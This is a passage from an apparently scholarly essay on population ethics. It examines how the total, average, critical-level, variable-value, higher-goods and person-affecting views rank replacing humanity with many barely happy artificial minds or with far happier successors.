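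Huemer also defends full transitivity with a "money pump" argument. Someone who preferred A to B, B to C and C to A could pay a small fee for each exchange and end up back where they started, but with less money.

His levelling step is harder to accept than Parfit's. Ninety-nine people gain 2 each for every original person who drops from 101 to 3, losing 98. The gains add up to 198, so the total rises, but anyone who doubts that many tiny benefits can outweigh one enormous loss has a reason to object. Parfit's smaller steps avoid such a stark trade-off, but they require dozens of comparisons, and transitivity has to hold across all of them.

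Horta and Rozas (2022) argue in *A Problem in Standard Presentations of the Mere Addition Paradox* that the usual form of the argument reaches a slightly more moderate conclusion than the total view. For instance, the history above ends with over 19,000 times the original total, but the total view would prefer even 1,100 people at 0.92 to the original ten. Huemer's version seems to remove this difference, because he can construct a suitable A+ whenever the total in Z is even slightly higher than in A.

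### Which step would be the phase-out?

Nobody disappears in Parfit's history, so the original ten people are still there after 21 rounds, at welfare 0.92. If those ten are humans and the newcomers are artificial minds, the argument leads to a vast mixed population in which humans live as poorly as everyone else, but not yet to a world without humans.

The addition could correspond to running artificial minds on energy that nobody was using. Once the whole resource budget is in use, newcomers have to take resources from those already there, so the addition is no longer harmless. Levelling would mean moving resources from humans to the other minds, but this soon reaches a physical limit, because no human could live on the 0.01 units that each small mind uses in the first example. O'Brien suspects that a large human population couldn't sustain itself below a practical "welfare floor". Levelling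 beyond that point would require a smaller human population.

The phase-out would therefore consist of a different step, in which a human is not born and the 1,000 units that would have supported her support 100,000 small minds instead. The total loses 100 and gains 1,000. This is not mere addition, because there is one fewer human life. It is also not levelling, because Huemer's levelling principle compares populations of the same size and his example keeps the same people.

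Parfit's argument extends to replacement if we add the premise that replacing one being with another at the same welfare level never makes an outcome worse. A world in which humans have sunk to the welfare level of the small minds is then no better than one with small minds in their place. The premise holds on the total, average and critical-level views, because on these views it doesn't matter whose welfare it is. But someone who accepts every step of Parfit's argument could still reject the premise, perhaps because they think the continued existence of humanity has a value of its own. They would avoid replacement but would still have to favour a world in which human lives were barely worth living.

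### Should we accept the conclusion?

Huemer and Tännsjö both accept the repugnant conclusion and argue that the intuition against it is unreliable. When people compare A with Z, they may be asking which world they would prefer to live in, without considering how many others get to live. Tännsjö adds that anyone who chose A would be very unlikely to exist there.

We also find it hard to imagine large numbers or to see how small quantities add up. Huemer notes that a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick would be about 18 million miles thick after fifty folds. A life that is only just good is also hard to picture, and we may imagine a slightly bad one by mistake.

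Tännsjö tries to weaken the intuition against Z further by changing the details. In his example, A contains ten billion blue whales, never hungry or worried, each with welfare of 1,000. Z contains a huge number of ordinary people whose anxieties and griefs almost cancel out their happiness, leaving each with welfare of 1. It is far from obvious that the whales' world is better. Tännsjö concludes that the intuition isn't about numbers or totals, because if it were, it would hold however we filled in the details.

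This is a good reason to distrust a general feeling about A and Z, but a weaker defence of replacement. The repugnant conclusion is a claim about *every* excellent population, so one exception refutes it, as Tännsjö acknowledges. The whale example suggests that some worlds like Z are better than some worlds like A, but it doesn't show that 100 trillion minds with almost no welfare would be better than a billion flourishing humans.

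Parfit resisted the repugnant conclusion partly because most of the good things in life would be lost, and he found Z less repugnant if the best of them remained. The people in Tännsjö's Z can still have friendship and music, whereas the small minds might have neither. Tännsjö answers that this is a separate concern about higher goods. That may be so, but it still bears on whether replacing humanity with the small minds would be an improvement.

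Huemer's point about barely good lives also creates a problem for anyone who wants to act on the conclusion. If we can't reliably tell welfare of 0.01 from welfare of −0.01, we could mistake a total of minus one trillion for a total of plus one trillion. The same error about each of the billion humans would change their total of 100 billion by only 20 million.

None of this refutes the argument from addition and levelling. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a review of Sebo's later work and two other books about the moral standing of animals and machines, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) agree that humanity deserves "radical deprioritization" if certain ethical principles are correct. But they add that one might find this result absurd enough to reject any principle that requires it. It is reasonable to reject the repugnant conclusion in the same way if one is more confident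 that Z is worse than A than that all of Huemer's premises are true. This still means giving up at least one of those premises, and Huemer argues that every existing theory that does so has consequences harder to believe than the repugnant conclusion.

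## Changing the formula: critical levels, averages, variable value and higher goods

People who can't accept that a vast number of barely happy minds would be better than a flourishing humanity often try to change the formula for adding up lives. Most of their proposals are answers to Parfit's world Z, so we should also check how each one ranks successors much happier than we are.

The resources that sustain the last section's billion humans, at welfare 100 each, could instead support 100 trillion small minds at 0.01 each. Suppose they could alternatively support ten billion super-beneficiaries at 10,000 each, which keeps Hong's ratio of ten successors for every human, each with a hundred times the welfare. Total welfare is 100 billion for the humans, 1 trillion for the small minds and 100 trillion for the super-beneficiaries, so the total view ranks both kinds of successor above humanity.

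### Critical levels and the sadistic conclusion

On a critical-level view, adding a life that is only just worth living doesn't improve the world. In *Revisiting variable-value population principles*, Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2022) credit Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson (1984) with the version that uses one fixed level, α, for every population.

If α is 5, each human contributes 95 and each small mind −4.99. The human world is worth 95 billion and the small minds' world −499 trillion, so the human world ranks higher. It would still rank higher with a critical level of only 0.01, because the small minds would then contribute nothing.

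The super-beneficiaries' world is worth 99.95 trillion, about a thousand times as much as the human one. Raising the critical level doesn't make the human world rank above it until the level passes 11,100, and by then each human life counts as a loss of 11,000. At that level, an empty world would be better than either population.

The repugnant conclusion also returns in a milder form. A hundred trillion minds at 5.001 contribute only 0.001 each, but together they contribute 100 billion, more than the humans' 95 billion. Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, thought this would be much less repugnant if lives at the critical level were "reasonably good", as John Broome supposes. That is a reason to set the level high, but a higher level also means that more good lives reduce the total.

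If some good lives count against an outcome, adding only people with bad lives can be better than adding only people with good ones. Gustaf Arrhenius called this the sadistic conclusion. Suppose the critical level is 5, and we must add either one person in torment at −10 or a hundred people with mildly good lives at 4. The tormented person lowers the value of the outcome by 15. The hundred lower it by 1 each, or 100 in total, so on this view it is better to add the person in torment.

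Suppose humanity keeps its own resources, and spare energy could run either the 100 trillion small minds or a trillion minds in agony at −100 each. The small minds would lower the value of the world by 499 trillion and the minds in agony by only 105 trillion. So the formula that counts against replacing us with the small minds also ranks adding a trillion lives of agony above adding a hundred trillion mildly pleasant ones.

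Parfit thought the name "sadistic" unfair, since people who hold the view would regret the suffering, but he couldn't see how the view could be true. A softer version gives lives between zero and the critical level no value, rather than negative value. The small minds would then count for nothing, and no good life would make the world worse. But it also wouldn't make the world worse if a trillion people had lives at 0.01 instead of 4.9. Parfit suggested calling this the Callous Conclusion.

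### Averages and the Egyptians

The average view rules out the small minds, however many there are, but favours the super-beneficiaries, even if there are only a few. If we ignore past lives, it implies that a single being with welfare of 101 would be better than a billion humans at 100.

We can't ignore the past, because the average covers everyone who ever lives. Parfit objects in *Reasons and Persons* that if the ancient Egyptians were happier than anyone since, adding flourishing people now might lower the average and so, on this view, make the world worse. Whether a couple should have a child would then depend partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were.

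Suppose 100 billion people have lived so far, with an average welfare of 20. A new child with a lifetime welfare of 30 would raise the average. If historians then discovered that past lives had averaged 40, the same child would lower it, although nothing about the child or anyone now alive would have changed. With the past average at 20, the average across all of history is about 20.8 if the billion humans come next, 927 if the super-beneficiaries do and 0.03 if the small minds do. Counting the past doesn't change the ranking in this case.

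But it can produce results that people don't expect from the average view. Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, point out that if future people will be better off than past people, a larger future can raise the average even when everyone in it is somewhat worse off than they might have been. With the same 100 billion past people at 20, adding ten billion future people at 60 would raise the overall average to 23.6, while adding twenty billion at 50 would raise it to 25.

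Like critical-level views, the average view leads to the sadistic conclusion. If ten people live at 100, adding one person at −10 reduces the average to 90, while adding ten people at 50 reduces it to 75. The two views are alike here because, as Tarsney and Thomas prove, the average view ranks additions to a large enough background population as a critical-level view would, with the background's average as the critical level.

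### Variable value

In 1983 the philosopher Thomas Hurka proposed a compromise, on which extra people matter a lot when there are few people and very little when there are many. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng gave a fully specified version in 1986. On these variable-value views, the value of an outcome is f(N) × Q, where f never falls as the population N grows. The formula gives the total view if f(N) is N, and the average view if f is constant. A variable-value view avoids the repugnant conclusion if f has an upper limit.

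One function with a limit is f(N) = K × N / (K + N), which is close to N for small populations and never reaches K. With K at ten billion, the humans' world is worth about 91 billion, the small minds' world about 100 million and the super-beneficiaries' world 50 trillion, so humanity again ranks above the small minds and below the super-beneficiaries.

The result for the small minds depends on K. If K is above about 11 trillion, the formula ranks them above the billion humans, even though f still has an upper limit. A view can avoid the repugnant conclusion and still give this ranking, because the repugnant conclusion is a claim about every excellent population. Bossert and colleagues count a view as avoiding it if there is some number of excellent lives that no number of barely good ones can beat, and that number may be larger than the number of humans.

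Parfit objected that the formula can't be right about suffering, because it makes additional misery hardly matter when many people are already miserable. If a trillion people live at −100, the formula with K at ten billion gives a value of about −990 billion. Adding a second trillion in the same condition lowers the value by only about 5 billion. Applying the diminishing weights to good lives alone would avoid this, but Parfit didn't think this restriction was plausible.

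The sadistic conclusion also returns. Suppose 100 billion people live at 100, and K is still ten billion. Adding a billion people at −100 leaves a world worth about 892 billion. Adding 100 billion people at 10 leaves one worth about 524 billion, because the newcomers lower the average so much while f can hardly rise.

Bossert and colleagues prove that this problem affects a large family of views. On these views, the value of a population of N people who all have welfare Q is f(N) × (Q − γ), where γ is a reference level that may be zero. The family includes the total, average, critical-level and variable-value views. The proof also requires a "limit property", which means roughly that if enough people at one welfare level join any group, the result is about as good as if everyone had that level. Any view in the family that has this property and avoids the repugnant conclusion implies the sadistic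 conclusion.

The theorem doesn't apply to views that lack the limit property. Theodore Sider described one in 1991 that counts the best life in full, the second-best at a fraction of its welfare, the third at a fraction of that, and so on, with a separate series for bad lives that starts from the worst. It avoids both conclusions and never counts an extra good life as a loss, but it gives priority to people who are well off. If each life counts half as much as the one before, two people at 10 are worth 15, while one at 16 and another at 1 are worth 16.5. The unequal pair ranks higher although its total welfare is lower. A being far happier than any human would come first in the series, so this view doesn't protect humanity from super-beneficiaries either.

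### Higher goods

In his later answer, Parfit gave up the idea that a number can represent the value of every population. In 2016 he defended the view that every life worth living adds value, and that this value doesn't diminish as the number of lives grows. Yet on this view, if enough people have high-quality lives, their existence is better than that of any number of people whose lives are, in certain ways, much less good. Philosophers call such a relation lexical superiority, by analogy with a dictionary, where every word beginning with A comes before every word beginning with B.

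The usual objection is that lives of different quality form a continuum. If enough extra lives can outweigh each small drop in quality, a long series of small drops leads from the best human lives to barely good ones. Parfit gave an example that fits the small minds well. Human beings descend in a continuous line from the earliest sentient animals. This reasoning would therefore imply that it would be better for enough of those animals to exist, with slight pleasures like a lizard's when basking in the sun, than for many people to live the best human lives.

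Parfit replied that comparisons between very different things are often imprecise. Being a doctor might be neither better nor worse for you than being a fairly successful writer, and also neither better nor worse than being a slightly more successful writer, even though the second writing career is clearly better than the first. So "not worse than" isn't transitive when comparisons are imprecise, although "better than" still is. Parfit could then say that a larger population with slightly less good lives is neither better nor worse than the smaller one before it, and that the last population in the series is definitely worse than the first.

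Arguments like Huemer's, which rely on adding people and levelling, are harder for Parfit to answer. When levelling would bring the best-off people from 200 down to 2, he argued that the loss of art, science, deep love and friendship makes the outcome worse despite its higher total. But suppose the original people go from 100 to 101, a million times as many newcomers arrive at 95, and levelling then puts everyone at 99. Almost no quality is lost, and nearly everyone gains. Repeating these steps still leads down to Z, so Parfit had to deny that this levelling makes things better. He admitted that the denial wasn't plausible in itself, but defended it as less implausible than the repugnant conclusion.

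Parfit seems to have become less comfortable with this way of arguing. Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues (2021), in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, quote a 2017 paper in which he called his earlier reasoning a mistake, because we can't reject strong arguments merely by finding their conclusions implausible. In 2016 he did more than call the conclusion implausible, since he weighed it against a particular premise. Even so, nearly all the support for his answer comes from how bad Z seems.

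If the small minds have no higher goods, Parfit's view ranks a large enough flourishing humanity above any number of them. But they might have a few. If a human gains 100 units of welfare over 80 years, a digital mind with the inner life of a human could gain 0.01 units in about three days. Parfit thought that a life of one happy day would be too brief to be good, but he found the repugnant conclusion significantly less repugnant when applied to such lives. His view therefore gives a weaker reason to reject 100 trillion minds of this kind.

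The view does not favour humans over successors who have more of the same higher goods. It might even strengthen the case for replacing us. If super-beneficiaries could enjoy goods as far above ours as friendship is above basking in the sun, then perhaps no number of human lives would be as good as a large enough number of theirs. The view would securely favour humans only over successors whose great welfare came entirely from lesser goods, such as intense pleasure without love or understanding.

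Budolfson and Spears object to a stricter lexical view, which the philosopher Erik Carlson explores, on which any amount of superior welfare outweighs any amount of inferior welfare. On this view, it is an improvement if one person gains an extra minute of opera while everyone else goes from lives with plenty of muzak and potatoes to lives of severe intestinal pain. Parfit's version can avoid that result because it gives priority to many lives of high quality, not to every minute of a higher good. But he doesn't say how many such lives are enough.

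### Giving up transitivity

The philosopher Larry Temkin has proposed a more radical answer, which denies that "better than" is always transitive. He argues that the considerations that matter may depend on which two outcomes we are comparing. For instance, inequality may matter when we compare a mixed population with a levelled one, but not when we compare two equal populations. A could then be better than Z even though a series of improvements leads from A to Z. Arrhenius, Ryberg and Tännsjö include rejecting transitivity among the replies to the repugnant conclusion in their *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry.

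This would block both Parfit's series and Hong's exchanges, since both rely on transitivity. But it wouldn't show that the last world in either series is worse than the first. Someone who compares a billion humans directly with ten billion much happier beings may still think the happier world is better.

Intransitivity also makes it hard to decide what to do. If outcomes form a circle in which each is better than the last, every option is worse than some other, and anyone who ranks them this way is open to Huemer's money pump. Parfit's appeal to imprecision causes less trouble because it doesn't rank outcomes in a circle.

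### Pressure from above and below

Most of these replies rule out replacing humanity with barely happy beings, but none reliably rules out replacing it with much happier ones. They avoid the repugnant conclusion by giving more weight to the quality of lives, and super-beneficiaries have better lives than we do. Hong describes humanity as awkwardly placed between demands from above and demands from below. Favouring the groups with the highest average welfare would mean giving everything to the super-beneficiaries, while doing all we can for the groups with the lowest would mean giving everything to insects, or perhaps to swarms of AI systems with even less welfare.

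The table uses the populations above and includes the square-root version of prioritarianism, which favours the small minds even more than the super-beneficiaries.

| View | A billion humans at 100 | Ten billion super-beneficiaries at 10,000 | 100 trillion small minds at 0.01 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Total | 100 billion | 100 trillion (better) | 1 trillion (better) |
| Prioritarian (square roots) | 10 billion | 1 trillion (better) | 10 trillion (better) |
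| Average | 100 | 10,000 (better) | 0.01 (worse) |
| Critical-level (α = 5) | 95 billion | 99.95 trillion (better) | −499 trillion (worse) |
| Variable-value (K = 10 billion) | 91 billion | 50 trillion (better) | 100 million (worse) |
| Higher goods | no number | better if they have the higher goods | worse if they lack them and there are enough humans |
| No transitivity | no number | a series of exchanges can't settle it | a series of small steps can't settle it |

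### Conditions that cannot all hold

Perhaps someone will find a better formula, but Arrhenius has proved that any formula must violate at least one condition that most people find very plausible. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, restates two of his theorems. The simpler one has four conditions:

- **Quality:** at least one population of equally well-off people with very high welfare is at least as good as any population whose members all have very low positive welfare.
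- **Dominance addition:** making everyone in a population better off, and also adding people with good lives, doesn't make the outcome worse.
- **Inequality aversion:** take any group at a high welfare level, and any two lower levels. If enough people at the lowest level join the group, it would be at least as good for everyone to have the middle level instead.
- **Egalitarian dominance:** if two populations are the same size, and everyone in one is equally well off and better off than anyone in the other, that population is better.

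A case like Huemer's shows the conflict. Suppose that ten billion people at 100 satisfy the quality condition. Dominance addition implies that raising them to 101 and adding a huge number of people at 1 is at least as good. If there are enough newcomers, inequality aversion implies that having everyone at 2 is at least as good as that, and egalitarian dominance implies that having everyone at 3 is better still. So a population at 3 is better than the original ten billion at 100, which the quality condition rules out.

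The total view gives up the quality condition. The average, critical-level and variable-value views give up dominance addition, because adding people with poor but good lives can make the outcome worse by more than the original people gain. Parfit and Sider give up inequality aversion, and Temkin can keep all four conditions because he denies the transitivity that connects them. Dominance addition is perhaps the easiest of these to doubt. Someone who believes that adding good lives can be bad has no strong reason to think that a small benefit to everyone else must always make up for it.

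The other theorem is broader and shows that every complete ranking of populations has at least one of six unwelcome implications. Two are the repugnant conclusion and a version of the sadistic conclusion. A third is that a population could be better than an equal one of the same size despite having lower total welfare and more inequality. A fourth is that a population could be better than another of the same size in which everyone is happier. A fifth is that adding some people could be bad while adding a larger and worse-off group would be better. The last is that no number of excellent lives could make up for one person's life going from barely good to slightly bad.

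Eckersley argues that AI systems that make important decisions about people's lives shouldn't have an objective that ranks every pair of outcomes. He suggests leaving some comparisons undecided. At least two of the four comparisons in the simpler proof must be left undecided, because if three hold, transitivity settles the fourth. Eckersley admits that it is then unclear how the system should act.

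### Whether the rivals avoid the conclusion at all

The average view's main attraction is that it never ranks Z above A. Budolfson and Spears argue that this is true only if we compare the two populations on their own, whereas in reality our actions add lives to a world that already contains others. Their earlier paper *Repugnant Conclusions* (2021) gives the formal version of this argument and holds that standard definitions of the conclusion leave out such cases for reasons unrelated to what makes it repugnant.

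Suppose a trillion wild animals exist at −1 each, whatever we choose. If we add the billion humans at 100, average welfare is about −0.9. If we add the 100 trillion small minds instead, it is zero, so the average view now favours the small minds. It would favour them even if each had a welfare of zero, because adding so many would still raise the average to nearly zero. The total view would then favour the humans, since minds at zero add nothing to the total, so the average view gives the more repugnant result in this case.

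The average view still doesn't rank Z above A, and one could reply that the additive cases are a different problem. But they are more relevant to replacement than comparisons between isolated populations are, because replacement would always take place in a world with a past and with other animals.

Budolfson and Spears claim that every total, average, critical-level and variable-value view leads to such results, as do prioritarian and egalitarian variants. They say these views also imply a *very* repugnant conclusion, in which adding the barely good lives is still better even when many lives full of suffering come with them. This does not seem to apply to the critical-level formula used here. With a critical level of 5, adding minds at 0.01 always makes the outcome worse and adding humans at 100 always makes it better, whoever else exists. The claim holds for such a view only if "barely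 good" means just above the critical level.

They also argue that disputes about axiology matter less to policy than philosophers suppose. On climate change, for example, the total and average views may both favour cutting emissions as fast as politics allows. All the numerical views in the table likewise favour the super-beneficiaries. But they disagree about the small minds, so a decision about creating them could depend on which view is right.

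Budolfson and Spears were among the 29 signatories of the statement by Zuber and colleagues, published in *Utilitas* in 2021. The signatories agree that an approach to population ethics can be adequate even if it entails the repugnant conclusion. Many plausible principles lead to that conclusion, but the signatories see this as no reason to doubt that ethics exists or makes sense. They also agree that other features of a theory matter and may prove decisive.

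They don't endorse the repugnant conclusion or the total view, and they take no position on whether avoiding the conclusion is desirable in a theory. The statement implies only that ranking Z above A isn't enough to disqualify a theory, so people can still consider that ranking a serious flaw. It doesn't imply that the small minds' world would be better than ours.

The signatories also disagree about why the three points are true. Some distrust our intuitions about huge numbers. Others treat the impossibility theorems as arguments for the repugnant conclusion, or doubt that we can define a life worth living without first settling which populations are better. Some stress that the enormous population may never be feasible, though that is less reassuring if it consists of digital minds. Another argument is that, on a person-affecting view, we may have no reason to prefer the smaller population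 if a barely good life is the best that each member of the larger one could have had.

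## Is it better for anyone? Person-affecting views

Person-affecting views start from the idea that an improvement has to be an improvement for someone. Every formula compared so far, by contrast, can rank one world above another even if nobody is better off in it. If ten happy successors exist instead of a human who would have been born, the total rises, but it's hard to say who has gained. The human never exists, so they lose nothing, and the successors wouldn't have been badly off without the exchange, because they wouldn't have existed.

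In *On Doing the Best for Our Children*, Parfit contrasts two ways of wording a utilitarian principle. On the impersonal version, we should increase happiness, while on the person-affecting version, it is better to do what affects people for the better. Jan Narveson defended the second kind. He argued in *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967) that non-existent people are not a special kind of people, so no one misses out when a happy person is never born. In 1973 he summed up the idea in a slogan: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people."

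Much everyday reasoning relies on this neutrality. Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, gives the example of safer roads. Economists who estimate the benefits count the extra years of life for the people saved but ignore the welfare of the descendants those people will later have, although it would usually come to far more.

### The procreation asymmetry

Few people are neutral about creating someone who will be miserable. *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (Frick 2014) defends the procreation asymmetry, the view that we have a strong moral reason not to create someone whose life will predictably be bad for them, but no reason to create someone just because their life would be good.

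It is easy to explain either why we have a reason not to create miserable people or why we have no reason to create happy ones, but harder to explain both. If happy lives make the world better and miserable lives make it worse, we have a reason to create happy people as well as a reason not to create miserable ones. If existing can't be better for a happy person than never existing, it can't be worse for a miserable person either, and the reason against creating miserable people seems to disappear.

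Bader, in *The asymmetry*, explains the two halves separately. He holds that existing can't be compared with never existing, so creating a happy person doesn't make things better and we have no reason to do it. He explains the half about miserable lives by comparing longer and shorter versions of the same life. A life with one unit of suffering a year has a welfare of −80 if it lasts eighty years, −40 if it lasts forty and −20 if it lasts twenty. Each cut makes the life better, and the cuts approach a length of zero, which is no life at all. Someone free to choose any length would therefore choose not to create it. A steadily happy life gets worse with each cut, so no similar argument counts against creating it.

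This gives us a reason not to create miserable beings without claiming that non-existence would be better for them. But the reason concerns what we should choose, not which outcomes are better. Bader still holds that adding a miserable life to a world makes it neither better nor worse, which many people will find harder to believe than the asymmetry. Pummer, in *Adding Happy People*, thinks that no defence of the asymmetry succeeds. He concludes that we have about as much reason to create trillions of happy lives as to prevent trillions of miserable ones.

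The asymmetry doesn't protect humanity from replacement, because it gives no weight to happy lives, whether human or successor, as a reason for creating them. If one in a hundred of the next ten billion humans had a life not worth living, those 100 million lives would count against creating that generation and none would count in favour. If one in a million of ten billion successors had such a life, only 10,000 lives would count against creating them. The asymmetry would therefore favour the successors over the humans, and an empty world over both. *Summary*, Southan's digest of a paper by the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, describes how the asymmetry seems to lead to anti-natalism, the view that we shouldn't create new people. Mogensen argues that it doesn't support that conclusion.

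### Strong views, weak views and the non-identity problem

*Group prioritarianism* (Hong, 2024) distinguishes strong and weak person-affecting views. On a strong view, one world is better than another only if someone is better off in it, and worse only if someone is worse off. On a weak view, being better for someone is one important way a world can be better, but a world can be better overall without being better for anyone.

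A strong person-affecting view blocks Hong's principle of beneficent replacement. On this view, replacing one human with ten super-beneficiaries is not an improvement, because nobody who exists in both worlds is better off. This argument relies on the assumption that existing can't be better or worse for someone than never existing.

Without that assumption, replacement could be good for the successors. If a human with welfare of 1 loses 1 by never existing, and ten successors gain 100 each by existing, replacement produces a net benefit of 999, as on the total view. Bader, in *Person-affecting utilitarianism*, accepts that a total view can be person-affecting if existing can be better or worse for someone than never existing, but denies that it can. He argues that one life can be better for you than another only if there are two lives to compare, and someone who never exists has no life.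 Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, is more open to the comparison. He notes that we can wish, for a person's own sake, that he had never been born without sounding strange, and thinks we can make sense of this without giving non-existence a welfare level. But he doesn't infer that a life that is good for someone must make the world better.

The best-known difficulty for strong views is the non-identity problem. As in Shiller's example of a polluting economy, a choice can seem wrong even though the people who suffer its effects would not otherwise have existed. Hong uses a version of Parfit's case in which people can either conserve or exploit the environment. The numbers show each person's welfare, and a dash means the group never exists.

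| | Present people | Future group A | Future group B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Conserve | 100 | – | 100 |
| Exploit | 110 | 50 | – |

Group A exists only if we exploit, and group B exists only if we conserve, so exploitation makes no one in either group worse off than they would otherwise have been. Only present people exist either way, and they gain from exploitation. On a strong person-affecting view, exploiting is therefore not worse than conserving, although most people think we ought to conserve.

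A weak view can accept that exploitation is better in the person-affecting respect but still give the expected answer, that conservation is better overall, because conservation leads to higher total and average welfare. But the same reasoning can favour replacing humanity if replacement raises total and average welfare.

A simple weak view might start with total welfare and then give *k* units of extra weight to each unit gained or lost by people who exist whatever we choose. Suppose there are as many future humans as present people. If exploitation gains each present person 10 but lowers the total by 40 per present person, conservation is better if *k* is below 4. In a replacement case, each present person loses 10 because there will be no human descendants, and ten super-beneficiaries at 10,000 exist in place of each future human at 100. The total rises by 99,890 per present person. Replacement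 is then better unless *k* is at least 9,989, so any weight small enough to favour conservation is far too small to block replacement.

A weak view doesn't have to include total or average welfare. It could include only a requirement that future people have decent lives, which might favour conservation without favouring super-beneficiaries. But then that requirement blocks replacement, and the person-affecting part of the view adds little to the case against it. Someone with a strong view can reject replacement more directly by denying Shiller's Future Beneficence Principle, which applies even when our choice changes who will exist. But they then lose the usual explanation of why we should conserve.

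### Why the two worlds are not equally good

Hong shows that, on a strong person-affecting view, a world in which ten successors replace a human can't be equally as good as the original, even if the replacement is neither better nor worse. He compares the first two worlds in his sequence: X₁, which contains only humans, and X₂, in which ten super-beneficiaries, including one called Super Siri, exist in place of one human.

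1. Suppose that X₁ and X₂ are equally good.
2. Let X₂+ be exactly like X₂, except that Super Siri has 100 times as much welfare.
3. X₂+ is better than X₂, because Super Siri is better off and nobody is worse off.
4. If X₂+ is better than X₂, and X₂ is as good as X₁, then X₂+ is better than X₁.
5. But nobody is better off in X₂+ than in X₁, since Super Siri doesn't exist in X₁. On a strong view, X₂+ therefore can't be better than X₁.

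Steps 4 and 5 contradict each other, so the supposition in step 1 must be false. X₁ and X₂ are incomparable, which means neither is better and they are not equally good.

Hong concludes that any two populations with different members must be incomparable, but his argument doesn't quite establish this. As he acknowledges in a footnote, a strong view can allow that adding a person is better if everyone else also gains, because then somebody is better off, which is what the view requires for an improvement. So if present people would be much richer and happier with artificial successors than with human children, a strong view could rank the world with successors higher for that reason, though it couldn't count the successors' own welfare in favour of replacement.

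A strong person-affecting view does not favour future humans either. Hong observes that a theorist who denies that creating a super-beneficiary makes the world better must also deny it of creating a human, and so has no reason to prefer the human. Unborn humans would lose nothing if humanity died out, whether or not anyone came afterwards. Only people already alive could lose, since they may want children or care about what they will leave behind.

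Rabinowicz's account of incomparability gives supporters of humanity a little more support. On his account, one thing is better than another if we are required to prefer it, and two things are "on a par" if we may prefer either. If a human future and a successor future are on a par, a person can prefer either one without making a mistake about value.

### Bader's same-number utilitarianism

Bader develops a person-affecting view that keeps more of ordinary utilitarianism. He objects to the impersonal total view because it treats people as containers for happiness. On his view, the goodness of an outcome consists only in how well things go for the people in it, considered together. Gains to some people can outweigh losses to others, and it doesn't matter who has which welfare level, or even which people exist. But since he rejects comparisons between existence and non-existence, he can't compare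 outcomes with different numbers of people.

Let D and D′ be two outcomes. On this view, D is at least as good as D′ if and only if:

- D and D′ contain the same number of lives, and
- the sum of welfare in D is at least as great as the sum in D′.

When the groups are the same size, this solves Hong's environmental case. A present person and a future person have 200 units between them if we conserve and 160 if we exploit, so conserving is better, even though it isn't better for any particular person. Bader rejects the condition that defines strong views because he thinks it wrongly rules out impartiality between different possible people.

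His formula also implies that replacement can be an improvement. A hundred super-beneficiaries at welfare 100 would be better than a hundred humans at welfare 1. But 101 or 1,000 super-beneficiaries would not be better, because the two populations would differ in size. It is odd that creating one more happy being, without making anyone worse off, should cancel the improvement. To improve on humanity by this standard, someone would have to create exactly as many successors as there would have been humans and leave the remaining resources unused.

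Bader's view can rank two futures only if they contain exactly the same number of lives, which would almost never happen over the many generations that gradual replacement would take. It would therefore give no ranking in nearly all realistic cases, including replacement by 100 trillion barely happy minds. It would also no longer favour an environmental conservation policy if that policy led to a single extra birth. Bader accepts that populations of different sizes are not comparable, but his answer to the non-identity problem then covers only a narrow set of cases.

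### Broome's objection

Incomparability also makes it harder to condemn real harms. Broome finds the intuition of neutrality attractive but argues that we have to give it up. According to this intuition, there is a range of welfare levels, from somewhere above a bad life to perhaps a very good one, at which adding a person seems to make the world neither better nor worse. The worlds with and without the new person must then be incomparable. As with Super Siri, they can't be equally good, because adding a person at the top of the range is better than adding the same person at the bottom.

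Rabinowicz illustrates what goes wrong with a family of three, assuming that levels 1 and 3 are both within the neutral range.

| | Adam | Eve | Cain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| World A | 3 | 4 | – |
| World B | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| World C | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The only difference between A and B is that Cain exists in B, so A is not better than B. C is better than B, since Cain gains 2, Eve loses only 1 and everyone ends up equal. So A is not better than C, because otherwise it would also be better than B. Yet Eve is worse off in C than in A, and the only other change is the addition of Cain, which was supposed to be neutral. A bad change combined with a neutral one ought to be bad overall, which would make C worse than A. Broome calls this neutrality "greedy" because it cancels out the harm to Eve.

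Broome's practical example is global warming. He expects it to kill tens of millions of people, but also to change how many people are born for centuries to come. If those changes are neutral in the greedy sense, they may cancel the badness of the deaths, and we could no longer say that global warming is bad overall, which Broome thinks is absurd.

The problem is even starker when the replacement is violent. In one future, eight billion humans live out their lives and have no successors. In a second, the same humans live just as well alongside ten billion successors at welfare 50. In a third, the successors kill the humans, who lose 40 units each, and use their resources to reach 150. Compared with the second future, the third has 320 billion units of loss and a trillion units of gain, so anyone who ranks equal-sized populations by their totals must call it better. If adding the successors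 was neutral, the third future is also not worse than the first, in which nobody is killed. A separate moral rule could still forbid the killing, but the ranking of outcomes would give no reason against it.

Rabinowicz replies that Broome uses "neutral" in two senses. It can mean that adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse, or that it makes no difference to the world's value. Something that makes no difference shouldn't cancel a harm. But an addition that makes the new world incomparable in value with the old one does make a difference, so we have no reason to expect it to leave other gains and losses unaffected.

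He also points out that Broome's own theory has a similar problem. Broome thinks there is one neutral level, which works like a critical level, but that its location is vague. Suppose two people live at 30 and 40 in one world, while in another both fall to 3 and a hundred new people also live at 3. If the neutral level is 1, the first world is worth 68 and the second 204. If it is 3, the first is worth 64 and the second 0. As long as both levels are possible, it is indeterminate whether the change makes things worse overall, despite the enormous loss to the original pair.

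The reply removes the charge of inconsistency, but anyone who hoped to ignore new lives when judging a harm still can't do so. This problem would be smaller if the neutral range were narrow, since adding lives could then cancel out fewer harms. In *On Parity and The Intuition of Neutrality*, Qizilbash argues that a view on which the two worlds are roughly equal can answer the complaint that the range is too wide.

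Broome suggests another way to save part of the intuition, by treating it as a claim about responsibility rather than value. A couple might do nothing wrong by not having a child, even if having one would make the world better. Similarly, people would have no duty to create successors whose lives would improve the world, but this wouldn't show that creating them was wrong.

### Once the successors exist

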